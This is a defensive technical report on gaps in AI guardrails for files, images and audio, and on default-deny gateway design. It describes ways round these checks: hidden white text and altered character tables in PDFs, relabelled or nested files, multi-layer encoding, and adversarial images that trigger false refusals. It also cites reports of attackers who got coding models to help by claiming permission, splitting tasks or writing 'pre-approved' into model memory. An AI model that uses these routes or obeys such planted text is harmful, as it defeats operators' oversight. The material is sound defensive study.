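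Checking audio would already cause a noticeable delay in a spoken conversation. AudioGuard took 1.4 seconds per recording on the researchers' own hardware, and Gemini 3 took 3.2 seconds over the internet. Delays like these encourage suppliers to set limits, such as Bedrock's 100 words or a fixed number of frames. Content beyond a limit goes unchecked, even though the product supports that type of content.

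Combinations of modalities are a further weakness. Text, images, audio and video can occur in 15 combinations, counting each one alone. Zhu and colleagues say that their training and test data mainly cover seven of these: each modality alone, and text paired with one other. The guardrails in *OmniGuard* accept the other eight too, but may not judge them correctly. For example, a bookshop customer could send the photo of the novel's cover with a voice note asking "How does this one end?" and no text, but Zhu's group has barely tested images paired with audio.

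## Documents, archives and linked files

A publisher's PDF catalogue may contain typed text, photographs of book covers and an editor's comments. Software has to identify the file type and extract the contents before the bookshop's guardrail can check them. The model's supplier does this separately, often with different software. If the results differ, the model receives different content from what the guardrail checked.

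### How software identifies a file

There are four common methods:

| Method | What the software looks at | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Name extension | the end of the file name, such as ".pdf" | anyone can rename a file |
| Declared type | a label that the sender attaches, such as "application/pdf" | the sender can attach any label |
| Leading bytes | the first few characters, which are "%PDF" in a normal PDF | some formats allow other bytes at the front |
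| Full parsing | the structure of the whole file | it is slow, and different programs can reach different results |

These methods can give different results for the same file. If a customer renames `catalogue.pdf` to `catalogue.txt`, software that relies on the extension will treat it as plain text, but software that reads the leading bytes will still recognise it as a PDF.

Sensitive Data Protection, the Google service that Model Armor can use to find personal data, relies on file extensions and declared types to decide how to scan content. According to Google Cloud's *Supported file types and scanning modes*, it scans a ".txt" file as plain text even if the file contains a table that it would otherwise analyse by row and column. It still checks the file, though probably less accurately.

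A wrong label does more damage if it determines whether the check runs. LiteLLM's gateway has sent attached documents to Model Armor since version 1.92.0. According to LiteLLM's *Model Armor*, the gateway uses the declared type, format or file extension to decide how to submit each attachment. Types that Model Armor's file interface doesn't support, such as images, pass through unscanned, and a PDF labelled as an image would presumably do the same. The model's supplier might then reject the file because of the wrong label, or it might recognise the PDF from its leading bytes and read it.

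### Antivirus scanners

Antivirus software had this problem long before AI guardrails existed. *Abusing File Processing in Malware Detectors for Fun and Profit* (Jana and Shmatikov, 2012) described 45 ways to get a known virus past a scanner. All 36 popular scanners they tested failed on some of these methods. The viruses were simple ones that the scanners recognised in ordinary files. The researchers changed only the file around the virus and checked that ordinary programs could still open the result.

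Some of the attacks exploited the way scanners identify files. ClamAV, an open-source scanner, compared a file's leading bytes with a list of formats and stopped at the first match. It skipped some formats, including MPEG video, because no major virus affected them. The researchers put an MPEG marker at the front of an infected archive, so ClamAV classified it as a video and didn't scan it. The unpacking program ignored the extra bytes and extracted the virus. A gateway that doesn't scan images gives attackers a similar reason to disguise other files as images.

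Other attacks exploited differences in how scanners and extraction programs read the same file. A TAR archive stores files one after another, each with a header that gives its length and a checksum, a number used to detect damage. The researchers put a false length in the first header, so that it pointed into the middle of the second. Most scanners ignored checksums. This seems sensible, because a damaged archive can still contain a virus. But they followed the false length, missed the start of the second header and never found the infected file. The `tar` program detected the wrong checksum, searched for the next header and extracted the virus. This attack got past 35 of the 36 scanners.

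Vendors have presumably fixed many of these faults since. But Jana and Shmatikov argued that writing a better parser wouldn't solve the general problem, because a scanner would have to copy how every program on every protected computer handles damaged files, including the bugs. It couldn't reject all irregular files either, because, according to a finding they cite, up to 68% of Windows program files in circulation departed from the official format in some way.

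### Web application firewalls

A web application firewall checks requests to a website for attacks, much as a guardrail checks prompts. *WAFFLED* (Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues, 2025) tested five of these firewalls with default settings, in front of seven popular frameworks for building websites. The researchers sent 373,670 requests, keeping the attack text unchanged but altering the structure around it.

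They found 1,207 bypasses, in which the firewall let the request through and the framework recovered the attack. According to the paper's abstract, all five firewalls were bypassed, but its results show bypasses only for Cloudflare, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud Armor and ModSecurity, and none for Amazon's. The total counts the same technique separately for each combination of firewall and framework. The techniques fall into 24 classes.

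One example used a web form sent in several parts, separated by a string of characters called a marker. The researchers specified one marker in the usual way and a second in two pieces, which an obscure internet standard allows. The firewall used the first marker and read only a harmless part, but the framework joined the two pieces, used the second marker and read the attack.

Akhavani and colleagues took Amazon's result as evidence that firewalls can prevent these bypasses by following the standards strictly. Strict compliance is easier for web forms, which have precise published rules, than for the loosely structured files that Jana and Shmatikov studied.

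### One PDF, several readings

PDFs are a particular problem because the format keeps a page's appearance separate from its text. Suppose the bookshop makes a one-page flyer for an author's reading. People and software could get different content from it:

| Content of the flyer | Person looking at the page | Software that extracts the text | Software that reads a picture of the page |
|---|---|---|---|
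| "Reading on Friday", in ordinary type | yes | yes | yes |
| "Free cake", as lettering in a photo | yes | no | yes |
| "Bring a friend", in white on white | no | yes | no |
| "Second draft", in the file's properties | no | sometimes | no |
| "Check the date", in a closed pop-up comment | no | sometimes | no |
| The starting time | 7 pm | 8 pm | 7 pm |

The guardrail misses the cake if it extracts the text while the model receives pictures of the pages, and it misses the line in white if it reads the pictures while the model receives the extracted text. A forbidden question, such as "How does the new novel end?", would get through in place of either line.

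The flyer's two starting times come from an optional table in the PDF. A PDF stores each character as a code, and the font determines the shape shown for that code. The table specifies which character to return when somebody searches or copies the text. This helps with unusual fonts and accessibility, but the table doesn't have to match the shapes. The flyer can therefore show a "7" and return an "8", with no hidden text for a filter to find.

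*PhantomLint* (2025), which presents a detector for hidden prompts, lists several ways of hiding words: white text, tiny text, text underneath an image and text outside the visible part of the page. It notes that people have found white text addressed to AI models in many academic papers.

In *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, Liu and Ming (2026) measured how often such differences reach a model. They built test PDFs with 25 kinds of mismatch, including hidden text, altered character tables and columns that software reads in the wrong order. Ten of the programs they tested can both display a PDF and extract its text. In all ten, the extracted text differed from the displayed page for at least nine kinds of mismatch, and it included text that was completely transparent on the page.

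The researchers then sent harmless documents to seven commercial AI services through their official interfaces and asked for summaries or short answers. Depending on the service, between 12 and 21 of the 25 mismatches made the model report something that wasn't on the visible page. A mismatch counted if it worked at least once in ten attempts, but most worked nearly every time. In 1,260 runs with the mismatches removed, no model gave the altered answer.

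This experiment compared how the model and a person read documents. It didn't test guardrails, but it shows that an operator can't choose a matching guardrail from the model's name alone. GPT-5.4 was open to 21 mismatches through OpenAI's interface but 17 through Microsoft Azure. Gemini 3 was open to 12 through Google's interface. In Google's web chat, no mismatches worked on documents of 1, 40 or 80 pages, but 21 worked on one of 120 pages. Liu and Ming think the web chat reads short documents as pictures and switches to text extraction for long ones, perhaps to save money. Users aren't told when it switches.

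### When the guardrail and the model read the same text

An operator could avoid the mismatch by giving the guardrail and the model the same extracted text. The guardrail would then receive "Bring a friend" without any sign that the line was invisible on the page, which might be the only suspicious thing about it.

In *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) argue that guardrails should inspect a PDF before software reduces it to text. They tested detectors on 2,919 PDFs, 973 of which contained hidden instructions. PromptGuard, a small classifier from Meta, received only the extracted text and caught about 25% of the PDFs with hidden instructions. A detector that used both the text and the PDF's structure caught 971 of the 973 and wrongly flagged 78 of the 1,946 harmless files.

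The difference between the researchers' detector and PromptGuard probably overstates the value of structure, because their detector was trained on PDFs from the same generator as the test PDFs, which PromptGuard hadn't seen. Detectors that used structure alone did poorly, so the text evidently mattered too. All the PDFs were artificial and one page long.

The detector also did poorly on some attacks left out of its training. One kind hid the instruction in an acrostic, where selected letters spell it out. The detector scored the attack PDF higher than its harmless counterpart in only 42% of comparisons, which is worse than guessing.

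Another option is to look for the mismatches themselves. Liu and Ming wrote a scanner that flags suspicious structures in under 0.3 seconds per PDF, compared with more than 20 seconds for converting the pages to images and running OCR. But the scanner raised a high-confidence warning about fonts in 6.8% of 4,722 published academic papers. All 30 of the warnings the researchers inspected were harmless, and most were caused by common typesetting software. The scanner can therefore pick out files for a closer look, but blocking everything it flags would block many legitimate papers.

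### Pictures inside documents

Google Cloud lists these document types for Model Armor:

| Kind | Formats |
|---|---|
| PDF | PDF |
| Plain text and tables | TXT, CSV |
| Word | DOCX, DOCM, DOTX, DOTM |
| PowerPoint | PPTX, PPTM, POTX, POTM, POT |
| Excel | XLSX, XLSM, XLTX, XLTM |

The list leaves out the older DOC format, web pages, ZIP archives and EPUB, the common e-book format that a bookshop's customers might well send.

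Model Armor also doesn't screen images inside files. If a customer pastes a photo of the forbidden question into a Word document, Model Armor screens the document's text but not the photo. A scanned PDF might contain no text to screen, because every page is an image.

Coverage also depends on how an operator connects Model Armor. Google Cloud says the integration with Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI product for workplaces, screens documents but not the images in them. The integration with the similarly named Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform doesn't screen documents in prompts or responses. An operator who read only the list of formats could assume that both integrations check PDFs.

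Google's Sensitive Data Protection, when used on its own, can read these images by running OCR on pictures inside documents, in regions that support image scanning.

Other gateways leave out the whole document. Bifrost can send text, PNGs and JPEGs to Amazon's Bedrock guardrail, but it doesn't send PDFs or other file attachments.

### Archives

A DOCX file is a ZIP archive, with the text in one compressed file and each picture in a separate one. Software has to unpack the archive before it can read the text. If someone puts the document in a ZIP file inside another ZIP file, the checker has three layers to open. Scanners commonly limit how many layers they open, because a small archive can expand to an enormous size, so they don't read anything nested deeper than the limit.

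The checker also has to support the archive's format. Sensitive Data Protection's discovery scans, which survey an organisation's stored files, open archives with 16 extensions, including ZIP and TAR. They recognise RAR and 7z archives but don't open them. Jana and Shmatikov found similar gaps in antivirus products in 2012. Every scanner they tested failed to support at least five of 11 archive formats, and one supported none.

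Sensitive Data Protection skips unknown files in a discovery scan. When it inspects cloud storage, it converts them to text by default and scans the result. For a compressed file, that text would mostly be gibberish, so finding nothing in it is little better evidence that the file contains no sensitive data than skipping the file would be.

A guardrail can't open an encrypted archive without the password. A customer could type the password into the chat, and a model that can run code might then be able to unpack the file. The content would become readable only after the guardrail's check, as in the encrypted-prompt attacks on Grok and Gemini.

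### Files sent by reference

An application can include a file's contents in the message or send only a reference, such as a web address or the identifier of an earlier upload. In a Gemini example from a Mintlify guide, the application uploads a PDF, then sends the model the file's address and declared type with a request to summarise the document. A gateway that handles only the summary request receives the address but not the PDF, while the model's supplier can retrieve the whole file.

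According to LiteLLM's *Model Armor*, the gateway never receives the contents of files sent by identifier, Google storage address or web link, so Model Armor can't scan them. LiteLLM blocks these requests by default, but operators can change a setting to let them through. It is less strict with attached images, which it forwards unscanned. LiteLLM also describes sending files by reference as the recommended method for Google's Vertex AI platform, so operators who follow that recommendation must either have their requests blocked or let the files through unscanned.

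Gateways could instead check files at upload, but some, such as AISIX, don't screen their Files routes. Files can also be too large to scan. In *Clarifying Gemini 2.5 Flash API Document Limits*, a developer quotes Google's documentation as allowing files of up to 50 MB, more than twelve times the maximum size that Model Armor will scan.

A guardrail could also download the linked file itself. It would need permission to read a file in the supplier's storage. A file on the web might change between the guardrail's download and the supplier's. If the bookshop corrected its flyer in between, the guardrail would check the old version and the model would read the new one. An attacker who controls the server could arrange this. To prevent it, the guardrail would have to pass on the copy it checked instead of the link.

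### Malformed files that a model can still read

A guardrail, like an antivirus scanner, has to predict how another program will read a file. But a model can often interpret malformed input that ordinary software would reject.

Akhavani and colleagues observed that most firewalls let malformed requests through because they couldn't parse them. Counting these requests as bypasses might have put the total at more than half of all the altered requests, but the researchers excluded them because website frameworks often reject malformed requests too, which stops the attack. A language model, however, can usually read a question in a web form with a missing marker, or in program data with a missing bracket. If an application passes such text to a model, requests that were harmless to a website would get readable content past the firewall.

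Instructions also survive damage better than viruses do. A virus generally stops working if part of its code is lost or rearranged, but a question such as "How does new novel end" is still clear with a word missing.

*Undocumented Behavior*, a post on Google's developer forum, suggests that some AI services accept more file types than their documentation lists. The documentation for Gemini 2.5 Flash listed only PDF and plain text as document types. The user reported uploading a Word file as raw binary data and getting correct answers about it. The user then uploaded a compiled C program, and the model returned the signature of its `main()` function, where the program starts. The user asked Google whether this was intended, but the thread showed no reply from the company as of January 2026.

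This is one user's account. The model could have guessed the `main()` signature, which is very similar in most C programs. The Word file is better evidence because its text is compressed, so if the answers really came from the file, something in Google's system probably unpacked it. In another thread, *The Gemini 2.5 Pro odel says it can read docx files*, someone who appears to be Google staff says the Gemini API doesn't yet support the format.

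Google's interface rejects some files based on their declared type. In *Gemini generateContent API*, a developer reported in 2026 that Gemini 3.5 Flash refused a file labelled as DOCX with an "Unsupported MIME type" error. But relabelling a file can get it accepted. In *About gemini-2.5-flash API*, JasonYeo asked about CSV and JSON files, and another forum member replied that the interface typically rejects those labels but accepts the same contents labelled as plain text. This workaround is harmless for CSV and JSON, because both are text formats, but it means that an operator can't rely on Google's list of accepted labels to keep a format away from the model.

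## Refusing what cannot be checked

Labels don't reliably keep a file away from the model, so an operator who wants to keep out unchecked content has to refuse it at the gateway. The gateway only has to establish that no check has examined the file, which it can do without interpreting the contents of a photo or a ZIP archive.

The reasoning behind this approach dates from 1975, when the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published a set of design principles for protecting stored information. One principle, fail-safe defaults, is that a system should refuse access unless a rule permits it, rather than allow everything that no rule forbids. MITRE cites their paper in its entry on failing open.

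Saltzer and Schroeder preferred listing what is permitted because mistakes in such a list tend to block access and get noticed quickly. Suppose the bookshop's programmer writes a list of permitted types and forgets PDFs. The gateway refuses the first PDF catalogue that arrives, the publisher complains, and the programmer corrects the list that afternoon. If the programmer instead writes a list of forbidden types and forgets voice notes, the gateway forwards every voice note unchecked. Customers get their answers, so nobody complains, and the mistake could last for years.

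Another of their principles, complete mediation, requires a check on every access to every object. They were wary of reusing an earlier result to save time, because circumstances might have changed. A gateway takes this kind of shortcut when it checks only a customer's newest message and treats the older ones as already passed.

Saltzer and Schroeder wrote mainly about which users could open which files. A guardrail also has to judge what a file contains, which is harder, but their argument about mistakes still applies.

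### Fail-safe defaults in current standards

NIST's catalogue of security controls applies the principle to networks. Under the rule, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Boundary Protection*, organisations deny all traffic by default and allow only connections that are "essential and approved". The previous edition had almost the same rule, which CSF Tools' *SC-7(5): Deny By Default / Allow By Exception* lists in the baselines for moderate- and high-impact systems. A firewall that follows the rule can block an unfamiliar connection without a check on whether it is dangerous.

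NIST's catalogue, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, also contains controls for filters whose job is more like a guardrail's: they inspect content as it moves between networks with different security requirements. The software that runs them must ensure that each filter finishes without errors. Rejecting content that breaks the policy does not count as an error. The system must also confirm that filtering is complete before it passes content on. NIST favours running the filters one after another because, when they run in parallel, content can bypass a filter or a filter may never start.

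MITRE's entry on failing open gives the example of a network switch, which normally sends each message only to its intended computer. An attacker can fill the switch's address table with forged addresses, and some switches then send every message to every computer, including the attacker's. MITRE suggests limiting the number of addresses for each connection, so that one connection can fail while the others keep working. An AI gateway could similarly refuse one attachment without shutting down the whole service.

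In 2025 OWASP also added failing open to its Top 10, a widely used list of web application security risks. It falls under a new category, "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions", which covers 24 kinds of weakness, according to Cyber Security News. eSecurity Planet's *OWASP Top 10 2025 Released* summarises the remedy as designing systems to fail closed, so that security controls still apply under abnormal conditions.

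Failing closed on errors doesn't stop a photo that causes none, however, so an AI gateway needs a broader rule.

### A default-deny rule for AI gateways

The coverage gap consists of content that the system forwards (F) and the model can understand (M), but the guardrail cannot judge (S). If the gateway forwards only content that the guardrail can judge, F lies entirely inside S and the gap is empty:

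if F ⊆ S, then (F ∩ M) \ S = ∅

This holds whatever M contains. Even if the bookshop switched to a model that can read ciphers or process video, there would be no gap as long as F stayed inside S.

A gateway can't observe S directly. It has only the type of each content block and the results that the checks return. The practical rule is therefore to forward a block only if its type is on an allowlist and every check required for that type reports that it examined the block and found nothing. In pseudocode:

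```
required = {
    "text":  [text_check],
    "image": [image_check, lettering_check]
}

function handle(request):
    checked = []
    for block in request.all_blocks:
        results = []
        if block.type in required:
            for check in required[block.type]:
                add run(check, block) to results
                # an error or timeout gives the result "error"

        if results is not empty and every result == "allowed":
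            add block to checked
        else if any result == "blocked":
            return refusal("This content is not permitted.")
        else:
            # unknown type, unknown result, "not examined" or error
            return refusal("We could not check this content.")

    if checked is empty:
        return refusal("There was nothing to check.")
    return model.answer(checked)
```

A block can reach the model only through the first branch. The `else` branch refuses everything the programmer didn't foresee, including a new block type from the model's supplier or a new result from the guardrail's supplier. Kong's plugin now refuses unrecognised results from Model Armor.

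The condition "results is not empty" is easy to leave out. In most programming languages, a test that every item in a list equals "allowed" returns true for an empty list, because no item fails it. Without the condition, an input type with no checks would pass.

The last line sends the model only the blocks in `checked`, so anything the loop didn't visit never reaches the model. For the rule to work, `all_blocks` must include the system prompt, earlier turns and tool results, and the gateway must run the same function whenever a tool returns something new. The gateway should also determine each block's type from its contents, since the sender can label a block as any type.

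The rule would still forward a question in Base64 if the text check reported that it had examined the message and found nothing. It would also miss harm that arises only when blocks are combined, unless the shop added a check on the whole message.

The separate refusal messages help honest customers, who learn that the shop couldn't check their photo and can type their question instead. An attacker also learns which types the shop can't check, but gains little from this if the gateway refuses all of those types.

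### LiteLLM's attachment settings

LiteLLM's integration with Google's Model Armor comes close to this rule for documents. LiteLLM's *Google Cloud Model Armor* describes two settings that relax it. `fail_on_error` is on by default and blocks a request if a check fails. `skip_unscannable_attachments` is off by default and concerns only files that the application sends by reference, so that the gateway has no data to scan. "Forwarded" in this table means forwarded without a scan:

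| Attachment | Default settings | `fail_on_error` turned off | `skip_unscannable_attachments` turned on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link or file identifier | blocked | forwarded | forwarded |
| Document over 4 MB | blocked | forwarded | blocked |
| Document data that won't decode | blocked | forwarded | blocked |
| Document that Model Armor fails to scan because of an error | blocked | forwarded | blocked |
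| Image included in the message | **forwarded** | **forwarded** | **forwarded** |

The second setting helps operators who send files to Google's Vertex AI by link. With only `fail_on_error`, they would have to turn it off to get their files through, and the gateway would then also forward oversized documents and let content through during an outage.

LiteLLM fails closed only on attachments it recognises as documents, so the bottom row is an exception to an otherwise strict design. An operator who reads "fails closed" in the documentation could reasonably assume that it covers photos.

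The gateway also blocks a document when Model Armor finds something in it, even if the operator has chosen to mask sensitive data instead of blocking it. Model Armor reports what it found but doesn't return a cleaned copy, so LiteLLM has nothing safe to forward.

When the LiteLLM gateway blocks an attachment because it couldn't scan the file, the error message gives the reason. For an oversized file, the message includes the file's size and the limit, so the sender can try again with a smaller one.

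### Unreadable parts of an AISIX stream

A model often sends its answer as a stream of small pieces called frames, so the user can start reading before it is complete. If an output guardrail is set to block, AISIX holds the frames back until the guardrail has checked them. On two of its routes, AISIX expects each frame's data to be a single piece of JSON, a common format for structured data.

According to *Guardrail Behavior*, AISIX removes a complete frame if it contains something else, such as plain text. The guardrail still checks the removed text, and a forbidden phrase in it blocks the whole answer. If the last frame is incomplete and unreadable, AISIX removes it without checking it. The user gets an answer with pieces missing, and the log records how many frames and bytes AISIX removed and why.

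If nothing readable remains, AISIX rejects the answer with the label `unscannable_body`. The label means that the guardrail received nothing to check, not that it found a violation. AISIX rejects such a stream even if the operator has chosen to fail open, because otherwise it would release data that it was holding back and that no check had read.

AISIX refuses data it can't parse, but it doesn't apply default deny to valid JSON frames of an unfamiliar type. If a model's supplier introduced a new type of event, AISIX would find no text to extract from it and would relay it unchanged. The documentation describes this as deliberate, because rejecting such frames would cut off correct answers that currently get through.

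AISIX's default settings have become stricter. Before version 0.11.0, a guardrail without an explicit fail-open setting let requests through unscanned when it couldn't reach the service it relied on. It now blocks them. A separate change makes the fail-open setting apply to keyword and personal-data guardrails, where it previously had no effect. If an operator had already turned it on for one of those guardrails, upgrading will make that guardrail stop refusing requests that AISIX can't read.

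### Milder responses than refusing a message

Instead of rejecting the whole message, a gateway could drop the unreadable block, quarantine the message until a check can read it, ask a person to review it, or send it to a model without tools.

| Response | What the customer gets | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the block | an answer to the rest | the answer may be wrong without it |
| Quarantine | a delayed answer | a suitable check may never become available |
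| Human review | a delayed answer | it is expensive, and the reviewer may miss hidden content |
| Model with no tools | an immediate answer | the model can still reveal what it knows |

Dropping a block can change the question. A customer might send photos of two books and ask which is better for a six-year-old. If the gateway silently dropped one photo, the model might recommend the other book without comparing them. The gateway should therefore tell both the customer and the model when it removes a block.

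When an agent calls a tool, the gateway can report a refusal as the result of the call. AISIX does this for tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to tools. It returns a result marked as an error, so one unreadable web page doesn't have to end the whole job. The agent can read the error and respond, perhaps by trying another source.

Quarantine suits content that a slow check will eventually read, such as a voice note awaiting transcription. It is less useful for a file type that none of the shop's software supports. A human reviewer can read more types, but would usually look only at the visible page of a PDF and miss an instruction in white text.

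A model without tools can't send an email or run code, which limits the damage that a planted instruction can do. It can still answer a forbidden question, so the bookshop would also have to remove the model's access to the publishers' summaries. The shop should also check the model's answer before passing it to its main agent, because the answer could repeat the planted instruction.

### What refusals cost

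The most obvious objection to default deny is that it blocks harmless requests. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests a day, 2% of them have attachments, and its guardrail can't read 5% of those:

1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 1,000 refusals a day

That is only 0.1% of all requests, but 5% of those with attachments. At two minutes each, human review would take about 33 hours a day, or the working time of four people.

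Whether the refusals are worthwhile depends on how many of them stop an attack. Let p be the share of unreadable attachments that are attacks, H the harm if one gets through, and C the cost of refusing an honest customer. Refusing does more good than harm if:

p × H > (1 − p) × C

If one unreadable attachment in 1,000 is an attack, the service stops one attack a day and refuses 999 honest customers. Refusing is worthwhile if a successful attack does more than 999 times as much harm as refusing an honest customer. That may well be true for an agent that can make payments, but probably not for a chatbot that gives out opening hours. The calculation assumes that every forwarded attack succeeds and that a refused attacker doesn't find another way in, so it somewhat favours refusing.

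Outages add to the cost. If a guardrail is available 99.9% of the time and the gateway fails closed, the service loses an average of another 1,000 requests a day, assuming steady traffic. With three required checks that fail independently, it loses about 3,000:

1,000,000 × (1 − 0.999³) ≈ 3,000

One attachment can also cause several refusals. Chat applications often resend earlier messages, so a refused photo may be sent again with the customer's next question. AISIX can limit its check to messages after the model's last reply, but the refused message never got a reply, so it is still checked. Unless the application removes the photo from the conversation, the customer may be unable to continue.

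An operator can reduce these problems by converting common formats into something the guardrail can read, or by telling customers which file types the service accepts before they upload. Counting the likely refusals before enforcing the rule also helps, but a product's trial mode may not provide that number. LiteLLM's logging-only mode for Model Armor doesn't scan documents in a message. AISIX's monitor mode can affect customers, because although it records policy violations and lets them through, AISIX still refuses requests it can't read unless the operator has chosen to fail open.

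### Attackers who cause refusals

Attackers can also exploit a guardrail by making it refuse harmless requests. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) altered harmless images so that guard models classified them as unsafe. In the attack they describe, someone posts such images on public websites, and the guardrail then blocks other people's ordinary requests that include them. A business could use this to make a competitor's service look unreliable.

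The researchers adjusted the pixels in images of everyday scenes so that the guard's internal representation of each image moved closer to those of many unsafe images. An attacker can't predict what people will ask about an image, so the researchers tested the altered images with realistic questions they hadn't used when altering them.

The researchers tested four openly available guard models. When they could change each colour value by up to 16 steps on the standard 255-step scale, between 75.6% and 85.9% of their attempts to get harmless images flagged succeeded, depending on the guard and the set of images. The guards wrongly flagged at most 0.4% of the unaltered images. The researchers could also get harmless images flagged specifically as violent or sexual about 77 to 81% of the time.

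Simple image processing helped only a little. In a test with smaller alterations, JPEG compression reduced the success rate against one guard from 78.4% to 71.2%, and smoothing the image reduced it to 61.4%.

The attack's main limitation is that it requires the guard model's internal weights. Images made for one guard fooled the other three less than 4% of the time, so an attacker who didn't know which guard a service used would have little success. Shi and colleagues treat the low transfer as an advantage for a hostile competitor, whose own service would keep working.

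An operator could use the low transfer by running two different guards and blocking an image only if both flag it. This should remove most of these false alarms, but it would also let through harmful images that only one guard catches. Default deny instead requires every check to pass, so each additional guard gives the attacker another way to cause a refusal.

The study concerns guards that read an image and misjudge it, so it applies to any service that blocks flagged images, whether or not the service also refuses unreadable ones. Refusing unreadable content gives attackers an easier way to cause trouble, because they need only a damaged file. People are unlikely to download and use a damaged picture, but an agent might fetch one from a public code repository without anybody looking at it. If one unreadable file stopped the agent's whole job, anyone who could add a file to the repository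 could halt the work, which is a good reason to refuse the file and let the job continue.

### Attackers who use plain words

Another objection is that real attackers may not need unusual formats. Cisco's security research group, Talos, studied prompt logs that AI coding tools had left on attackers' computers. It reports in *Keep going bro you've got this* that the attacker usually just claimed to have permission, and the model complied.

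Some attackers claimed to own the computers they were targeting or described the work as a security competition. Others split a harmful project into tasks that each looked harmless. One wrote into the model's persistent memory that all targets were "pre-approved", so that the claim applied to every later session. *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the pattern wasn't confined to one supplier.

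The models sometimes resisted. One refused to run an attack program against a live website without written authorisation, and another objected to an operator building a tool to flood websites with traffic, but only after supplying the basic tool. When a model refused to look for weaknesses in a Telegram app, the attacker switched to an uncensored model that did the work, which a guardrail on the original service can't prevent.

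Cisco Talos calls the collection "significant" but doesn't give the total number of logs or attackers, so readers can't calculate how often each method worked. The sample may leave out more careful attackers. It consists mostly of people typing instructions to coding tools, where photos and voice notes would have been little use. Talos also doesn't separate failures of a guardrail outside the model from failures of the model's own training.

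We can also learn little about prompt injection from the logs. When an attacker hides an instruction in a PDF, the evidence is likely to be in the victim's logs, because the victim's model reads the file. A company with limited money should probably still start by improving its checks on plain text, but the findings don't show that attackers would ignore an unchecked route once those checks improved.

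Default deny would have stopped few of the attacks in these logs, since the requests were readable text. The entry in persistent memory is a partial exception, because a gateway that required a check on everything sent to the model would at least examine it, while one that checked only the newest message would miss it. In Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), Nick Biasini of Talos advises companies, "Don't trust model guardrails." He recommends logging what AI agents do on a company's network and setting traps for hostile ones, which could help even when an attacker's wording gets past every filter.

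### When failing open is reasonable

Failing open makes sense when an unchecked message can do little harm and a refusal can do a lot. A museum's chatbot that answers from public web pages could reasonably stay available while its guardrail is down. A service that helps people in an emergency might also have to answer, despite the greater possible harm, because a refusal could itself be dangerous.

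It also matters who controls the failure. During an ordinary outage, most messages come from honest customers, and an attacker would have to be lucky or quick to benefit. A sender who uses an unreadable file type can make the check fail whenever they want. An operator therefore has a better case for failing open during brief outages than for forwarding unknown types, unless attackers can cause the outage, perhaps by flooding the guardrail with requests, much as they can fill a network switch's address table.

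The available settings don't always match this distinction. AISIX's fail-open setting covers both unreachable services and requests that the gateway can't read, so an operator who uses it to stay online during outages also lets unreadable requests through. LiteLLM's setting for linked files still blocks requests during outages but forwards linked files unscanned, even though the sender decides whether to use a link.

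Whichever setting an operator chooses, the system should record every message that goes through unchecked. When a guardrail fails open, AISIX stores the reason, such as a timeout or an unreadable body, and operators can set up alerts based on it. The record is incomplete because on some routes AISIX replaces data it can't decode and checks the rest without recording a bypass. A record also can't undo the harm. If the bookshop discovers that its model revealed the novel's ending, it can fix the gateway, but only after the customer has read the ending.

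The bookshop could instead prepare a reduced service for outages. When the guardrail stops responding, the gateway could send typed questions to a model with no tools and no access to the publishers' summaries. Customers could still ask about opening hours and prices, but the model could not reveal unpublished endings.

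## Converting input, and checking at other points

The bookshop would lose customers if it refused every photo and PDF. It can keep many of them by converting attachments into a form its guardrail can read, usually plain text, and refusing only what won't convert. Turning content into one standard form before checking it is called canonicalisation. In its guide *CWE-180*, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) tells programmers to standardise text before they validate it, because a disguised file path can otherwise get past the check.

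### Decoding in passes

For a message or attachment, the gateway would do the following:

1. Identify the type from the contents, not the label.
2. Decode any encoding and unpack any archive.
3. Normalise the characters, for example by replacing look-alike letters and removing invisible ones.
4. Extract the text from documents.
5. Check the result.

One pass may not be enough, because extraction can uncover more encoded text. People can also encode a message twice. A filter that blocks "hello" would find nothing to block in this string until the second pass:

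| Passes completed | Text | Does the filter match? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | YUdWc2JHOD0= | no |
| 1 | aGVsbG8= | no |
| 2 | hello | yes |

MITRE gives the same advice about decoding before validating, but also warns programmers not to decode the same input twice. CVE Find's *CWE-174 Detail* explains that the danger arises when a protection runs between the two decodings, because it checks text that will change again. An AI gateway that decodes once, checks and forwards has this fault, because the model can do the second decoding itself. The gateway should therefore finish all its decoding, including any second pass, before the check.

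It also has to stop somewhere:

```
function convert(content):
    for pass in 1 to 4:
        type = identify(content)
        new = extract(normalise(decode(content, type)))
        if size(new) > size_limit:
            return "not examined"
        if new == content:
            return content      # nothing left to convert
        content = new
    return "not examined"
```

Four passes handle up to three layers of encoding, because the last pass has to confirm that nothing changed. If the program returns "not examined", the gateway refuses the content.

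Base64 alone wouldn't overload this program even without a limit. Each decoding makes the text a quarter shorter, so all the versions together are less than four times as long as the original. Compression is more dangerous, because if each layer of an archive expands a thousandfold, 1 KB becomes 1 MB after one pass and 1 GB after two. Guessing the encoding can also overload a program. If it tried ten decoders on every version and kept all the results, it would have 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 versions to check after three passes.

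Most of those versions would be gibberish, because ordinary words can look encoded. The word "book" is valid Base64, and it decodes to an "n", an unreadable byte and a dollar sign. The decoder therefore has to test whether its output looks like language, and text in an unusual cipher or a rare language may fail that test.

Normalising characters can also damage legitimate text and miss look-alikes. The standard Unicode procedure for merging equivalent characters turns "E = mc²" into "E = mc2", but it doesn't convert a Cyrillic "е" to a Latin "e", so look-alikes need a separate table. Replacing every Cyrillic "е" would damage a message in Russian. Persian spelling uses an invisible character between some letters, so stripping all invisible characters would misspell some Persian words.

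### Forwarding the copy that was checked

Conversion protects the model only if the gateway forwards the converted copy. If the gateway checks that copy but forwards the original, the model may decode the original differently or process content that the converter dropped. When the shop transcribes a voice note, for example, the model should receive the transcript, not the recording.

This rule also removes the problem of two programs reading one file differently. The shop's converter may well misread a damaged PDF, but whatever it misses isn't in the copy, so the model can't read it either. The guardrail can still misjudge the copy.

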